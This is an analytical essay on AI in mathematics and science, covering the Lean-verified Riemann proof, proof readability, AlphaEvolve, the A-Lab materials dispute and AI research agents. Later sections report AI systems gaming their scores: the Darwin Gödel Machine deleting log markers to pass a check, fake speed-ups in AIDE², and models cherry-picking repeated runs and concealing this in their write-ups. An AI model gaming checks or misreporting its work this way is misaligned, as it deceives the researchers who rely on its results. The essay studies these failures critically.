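Before proof assistants were practical, mathematicians relied partly on what Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, call the smell of a proof. An experienced reader can often tell whether an argument is convincing before checking its steps, for example by seeing whether it has a clear plan for the hardest part. This worked fairly well for human authors, whose writing reflects how they think, but it works less well for AI systems, which can write a polished argument around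 an elementary mistake. Formal checking makes this kind of judgment unnecessary, but only for what is written in the formal language.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a correct Lean proof can sit beside a written proof that it doesn't support. In a simple example, they asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

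The faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT's Lean translation used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it because the theorem is true. Someone who saw only that the translation had passed might wrongly conclude that the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues' main case is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026 the company announced that solutions to these equations can blow up, meaning they become infinite within a finite time. It published a 166-page written proof and what it described as a Lean formalisation of the results. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. In one written lemma, controlling an output function to a given level of smoothness requires four extra derivatives of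 the input. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different infinite series. A bound on the fluid's pressure also differs, as does its proof.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that it doesn't show the written proof to be right, though they don't say the written proof is wrong. They also prove that no program could translate every possible mathematical text faithfully, because resolving a text's ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, so experts can still compare one written lemma with one Lean theorem, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

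The mismatch matters mainly to people who want to learn from the proof, because a student who works through the written paper may learn an argument that nobody has verified. Alpöge's release had no written proof, so it avoided this problem, but the explanations now appearing could bring it back. Rubinstein guards against this by saying which results his draft takes from the Lean code.

A proof that people can read may also be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months, but that readers using AI models found problems within hours. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found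 293 false statements and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

### Is a proof nobody understands a proof?

Some critics think that Alpöge and Claude have settled the question without providing what mathematicians need from a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, mainly because a proof normally frees its readers from having to trust anyone. If you doubt a theorem, you can in principle go through the argument yourself and see why it must be true. With 17 million lines of code, you have to trust a program instead.

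Philosophers had a similar argument after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already trust one another about fields outside their expertise. Anyone with a large enough computer can also rerun the checks on the Riemann proof, so nobody has to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. The objection therefore seems weak as a reason not to believe the theorem. It is stronger as a complaint about ideas, because a reader who reruns the checks learns nothing to use on another problem. Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, made this complaint shortly after the announcement: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

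DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that a machine-checked proof nobody can read does not function as a proof at all, because it conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. For the Riemann hypothesis, such a proof arguably conveys much less. If mathematicians are already 99% sure the hypothesis is true, learning that it is true gives them about 0.014 bits.

But even a little remaining doubt can matter when many other results depend on the answer. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) celebrates the proof partly because mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody systematically goes through the literature deleting the "if", and that good conditional work is valuable either way.

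One counterexample is the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. To test a number n, a computer does a calculation with a smaller number, called a base. A prime passes for every base, while a number that isn't prime fails for most of them. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, a number that isn't prime must fail for some base no greater than 2(ln n)², which is about 3.8 million for a number of 600 digits. Before November, passing for all those bases proved that n was prime only if the hypothesis was true. Now it proves this unconditionally. The practical gain is small, since computer scientists found another method in 2002 that doesn't need the hypothesis, but people running the test can rely on the theorem without understanding its proof.

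Yates also calls the proof mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison fits how far the system went beyond its human partner. By Alpöge's own account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It fits the reward less well, because a move that wins a game of Go does everything its player wanted even if it is baffling, whereas passing a checker is only one of the things mathematicians want from a proof.

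### Five stages that used to go together

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had described the possibility of such a proof three months earlier. In an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, starts from the goal of solving as many problems as possible and keeps finding that it leaves something out. He ends with five stages:

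1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory, often with a better proof than the first one.

In the past, work on one stage usually helped with the others. Solving a hard problem usually required a new technique, which the solver then had good reason to explain to colleagues and students. Mathematicians could therefore reward whoever solved a problem first and expect the other stages to follow. Tao thinks AI will break this link through Goodhart's law, since a system can get very good at the first two stages without contributing to the others. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, similarly wrote in an open letter that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

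The Riemann proof went through the first two stages at record speed, and the third is under way. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to condense the Lean code into a far shorter proof with the same conclusions, in editions of about 76,000 and 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's group checked the shorter edition, and six different checkers accepted it. McBurnett lists other efforts, including a 73-page account that states which steps it takes on trust. He also reports that the company Axiom extended the method to other number systems within ten days, although its work still depended on three published theorems that Axiom hadn't formalised. So the original proof was already useful to people who could not have explained all of it.

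AI proofs may be hard to read partly because models build too much from scratch. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what came earlier in the book. They compared the facts each proof cited with those cited in a standard English translation. They measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of facts cited in both by the number cited in at least one. Separate attempts by the same model had an average similarity of about 0.68, while the model's proofs and Euclid's averaged about 0.37. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and other starting points, compared with 13% in the human text.

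A human reader would usually prefer a familiar theorem to be cited rather than derived again. But Li and colleagues had only one human version to compare with, so their experiment doesn't show how much two human authors would differ. Proofs in Euclid are also far shorter than Alpöge's.

### Wanting a proof that explains

The Riemann hypothesis is true regardless of what anyone prefers. Mathematicians who called the proof an empty triumph couldn't make it invalid, and the false statements in Masullo's draft would still have been false if every mathematician had loved it. But whether the proof is the kind of success mathematicians want does depend on what they value. Someone who needs to test large numbers for primality may want only the theorem, while a number theorist may want an idea that works on the next problem and might accept less certainty to get it.

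A reward that depends only on a proof checker, like the one used to train AlphaProof, is the same for a clear proof as for an obscure one. Engineers could add a reward for clarity based on readers' preferences, just as they have trained models to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The checker would still have to accept each proof, so readers' preferences couldn't get a false theorem accepted.

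Readers can still be wrong about whether they have understood. Tao warns that AI systems can write proofs too smoothly. In a human proof, an awkward remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled, and so where the reader should slow down. A polished text can make the hardest step feel as easy as the routine ones. Readers would probably prefer the polished text even though they would learn less from it, and a model trained on their preferences would learn to write that way. It would be better to test whether readers can use the idea on a new problem, as Schut and colleagues did with their grandmasters. Length would also be a poor measure, since the edition of Sernau's meant for reading is about four times as long as the compact one.

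The order in which these rewards apply also matters. Tao thinks authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a verified proof no human can properly explain is incomplete. This makes sense as a rule for journals, because referees have little time and it would discourage people from claiming credit for work they don't understand. But it would have been a mistake to apply the same rule to what a system may produce. Alpöge said he hadn't mastered all the mathematics in his proof, and others began shortening and explaining it only because he released it anyway. If Claude had been trained to discard any argument its users couldn't follow, these people would have had no proof to work on.

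## Discovery where checking is slow, costly or easy to game

Because Lean had checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could rely on it before they understood it. Most research has no proof checker, but researchers can usually test whether an idea works. A computer can time a new sorting program in a second. A chemist may need a day to make a compound and identify it, and a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks may take years.

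*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checks cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Human judgment matters more when a system can test only ten ideas rather than a million, because someone has to choose which ten to test.

### Searching with an automatic score

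AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. A person describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describe it, the system then repeats a cycle:

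1. It picks some of the better programs from its collection.
2. A language model changes them to make new candidates.
3. The evaluator runs the candidates and scores them.
4. The system adds the best working candidates to the collection.

If the system kept only the highest scorers, the collection would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two remedies. The system can run several separate populations, or it can keep good programs of different lengths and complexities, so that a long, odd program survives even when a short one scores better. This kind of search deliberately protects some minority answers, which preference training can almost eliminate.

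In one of its best-known results, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The standard method takes 64, and one based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. The entries can themselves be matrices, so a computer can apply the method at several levels, and the saving compounds. For matrices with about a million rows, applying it at ten levels would take about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (48/49)¹⁰ is about 0.81. Anyone can confirm the method by multiplying out the algebra, whether or not it looks natural to an expert.

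The approach doesn't depend on one company's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still put a lot of knowledge into the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and rewards that would steer the search towards valid solutions. The evaluator also can only score programs that the language model proposes, so if preference training has made the model less likely to propose strange ideas, even a perfect evaluator won't correct that.

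### Searches that exploited their scores

EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, is an early example of a search exploiting its own scoring. It invented rules of thumb and gave more credit to those that had contributed to discoveries. It learned to fake contributions in the list of discoverers, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese guide to self-improving AI, *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026).

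The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on programming tests. Its developers also tried to stop it from falsely claiming to have used tools. They checked for this using markers in the system's logs, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) lists this case alongside AIDE², a system from the startup Weco in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. The rewritten agent beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years, but the search also produced fake speed-ups.

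卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that hidden tests and private scoring worked better against such cheating than instructions not to cheat. In AIDE², though, hidden tests reduced the cheating without ending it, according to 虎嗅网. A hidden test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each time engineers use it to choose between versions, they select for whatever passes it, including versions that exploit its flaws.

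### The A-Lab's "new" materials

Software often has to interpret laboratory measurements, so they may still be exploitable even if they seem safer than scoring code. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tries to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Robots mix and heat powders, then X-ray the product. Machine-learning software identifies the compounds present, and the system uses the result to plan its next recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

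The software identifies a crystal from the angles at which it reflects X-rays strongly. These follow Bragg's law:

wavelength = 2 × (spacing between layers of atoms) × sin(angle)

With X-rays of wavelength 0.154 nanometres, layers spaced 0.4 nanometres apart give a strong reflection at about 11°. If two metals are mixed at random across the layers, every layer is the same on average and the structure repeats every 0.4 nanometres. If the metals alternate from layer to layer, the structure repeats every 0.8 nanometres, which adds a reflection at about 5.5°. That extra reflection can be very faint when the two metals scatter X-rays similarly, so an ordered compound and a disordered one are easy to confuse.

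Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton thought the A-Lab had mistaken known compounds for new ones. They and their co-authors re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and found that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The A-Lab's calculations had predicted only ordered versions of these compounds, which therefore looked new. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the automated X-ray analysis was at a "completely novice human level" and that the laboratory had probably discovered nothing.

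Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but a weaker defence of the word "novel", which readers would take to mean new to science.

In *Author Correction* (2026), published in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, and they replaced "novel materials" in the paper's title with "inorganic materials". They had also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound from the discussion because it had been in the training data by mistake. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The A-Lab apparently made most of what it set out to make, but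 that doesn't show that the compounds were new.

If engineers had rewarded an agent for every "new compound" the software reported, the agent could have increased its reward by making slight variations on known solids. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products were substituted versions of the same compound with identical X-ray patterns. A reward from a real furnace and X-ray machine is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, but it can still include mistakes by the software that interprets the X-ray patterns.

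Some newer systems deal with this by considering more than one explanation or taking more than one measurement. Ceder's group has since developed software called Dara, which tests many combinations of compounds against an X-ray pattern and can report several that fit. In 2024, chemists at the University of Liverpool described mobile robots that take samples to two instruments, one that measures the masses of molecules and one that measures their magnetic response. The robots also repeat promising reactions to see whether they get the same result. However, Latturner thinks automated discovery is easier with molecules, which the Liverpool chemists work with, because changing a molecular compound's composition usually changes its structure in an obvious way.

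### Outcomes that take years

When a result takes years to appear, researchers often measure an early sign of it instead. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. A doctor could see within days whether the drug was suppressing the irregular beats.

A large American trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo. An AI system rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have learned to recommend these drugs, and many cardiologists would have approved its recommendations, because the harm became clear only when the trial counted deaths.

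### AI agents that do AI research

In AI research, a computer can measure within hours whether a training method improves a model, but researchers may take years to find out whether the idea behind it is important. In two experiments in 2026, researchers gave AI agents a whole research project and closely examined the results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to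 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs and used the luckier scores. If a useless method's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run will show no gain on average, but the best of ten will show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was running repeats "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work the models had drawn on.

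Newer models that already knew the human method still didn't match its score. GPT-6 Astra did best among them by partly reconstructing the method, without citing its source. So carrying out a good idea was difficult for these models too.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data differ from what a model was built to handle. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

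The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed computing faults and ran hundreds of experiments. Their opening hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small or poorly chosen tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

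Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents were fairly honest about their results, but honest reporting alone doesn't make research good. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

The evidence covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the text. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, but stronger models have since appeared and may well do better.

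### Why approval of a write-up is a poor target

Developers could train research agents by asking experts which write-ups they prefer. A reader of Sol's write-up would have had no reason to suspect the repeated runs, and would probably have preferred it to an otherwise identical one that admitted them. Training on that preference would teach the model not to disclose repeated runs. Epoch AI's researchers found the problem by reading the models' working, which takes far longer than reading a summary.

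Readers also reward caution that takes no effort. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the same model that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded to serious criticisms mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although the criticisms called for better data or a new approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. The AI reviews look promising as a training signal because they raised many of the faults that the human experts considered decisive. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good.

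Peer review also depends partly on luck. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI conference NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were run again. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, an agent that submits 20 of them has about an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and anyone who sees only the accepted paper will overestimate the agent.

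It would be safer to reward the result someone else gets when they repeat the work. A fresh run of a useless training method shows no gain on average, however persuasive its write-up is. The reward should also take account of every attempt the agent made, including any it left out of its report. Repeating work takes time and money, though, and researchers already have more ideas than they can test.

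### More hypotheses than tests

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

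Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the team recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The survey also didn't measure whether the waiting hypotheses were any good.

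Still, we should expect this pattern when ideas become easier to generate but not to test. *From prediction to realization* notes that AI has identified millions of apparently stable inorganic structures, but chemists have made only several hundred. More robots will help in some fields. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that laboratory automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

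### What to test first

Suppose a laboratory can run one of two experiments next. The first takes a week, has a 50% chance of success, and would produce a result that the director values at 2 points. The second takes four weeks and has a 5% chance of success, but its result would be worth 100 points. A simple way to rank them is

priority = probability of success × value of the result / time needed

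This gives 1 point a week for the first experiment and 1.25 for the second, so the long shot should go first. If its chance of success were 3%, its priority would fall to 0.75 and the order would reverse.

The director's preferences can set the 100 points, but the 5% is a prediction that may be wrong, and the director's choice reflects both. Scientists' ratings of untested ideas also lean towards the familiar. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas and tended to favour those that resembled their own.

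AI may already be influencing these choices. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Codreanu told Gamble that AI could help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but that deciding how to trade these off is the hard part. For now, people usually make the final choice. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists often ask ChatGPT for broad directions to explore, but typically bring the specific research question themselves.

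### What risk to accept and when to stop

A failed drug trial can kill people, whereas a failed search for a faster program only wastes some electricity. Evidence can help researchers estimate how likely a drug is to cause harm, but it can't determine how much risk a patient should accept for a chance of recovery. Even if an AI system found the most informative trial possible, the people taking part would still have to consent. The decision about risk also can't wait for certainty. The organisers of the heart-drug trial stopped giving patients the two drugs early. Continuing would have made them surer that the drugs were dangerous, but more patients would have died.

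Stopping a line of research involves a similar mixture of evidence and preference, and the agents that gave up on their best ideas mostly got the evidence wrong. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, and an experiment gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the experiment is so small that it would miss a real effect 60% of the time, a negative result leaves the probability at

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

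A null result from a larger experiment, one that misses a real effect only 10% of the time, would lower the probability that the effect is real to about 3%. An agent that treats null results from small and large experiments alike will abandon good ideas too soon, and its users' preferences can't justify that mistake.

Whether a 14% chance deserves another month of work depends on what people want and what else they could do with the month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that even in AI research, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Developers could train agents on those decisions, but they would also need to record the reasons, because a researcher who drops a project may have decided that the idea is false or just found something more interesting to do.
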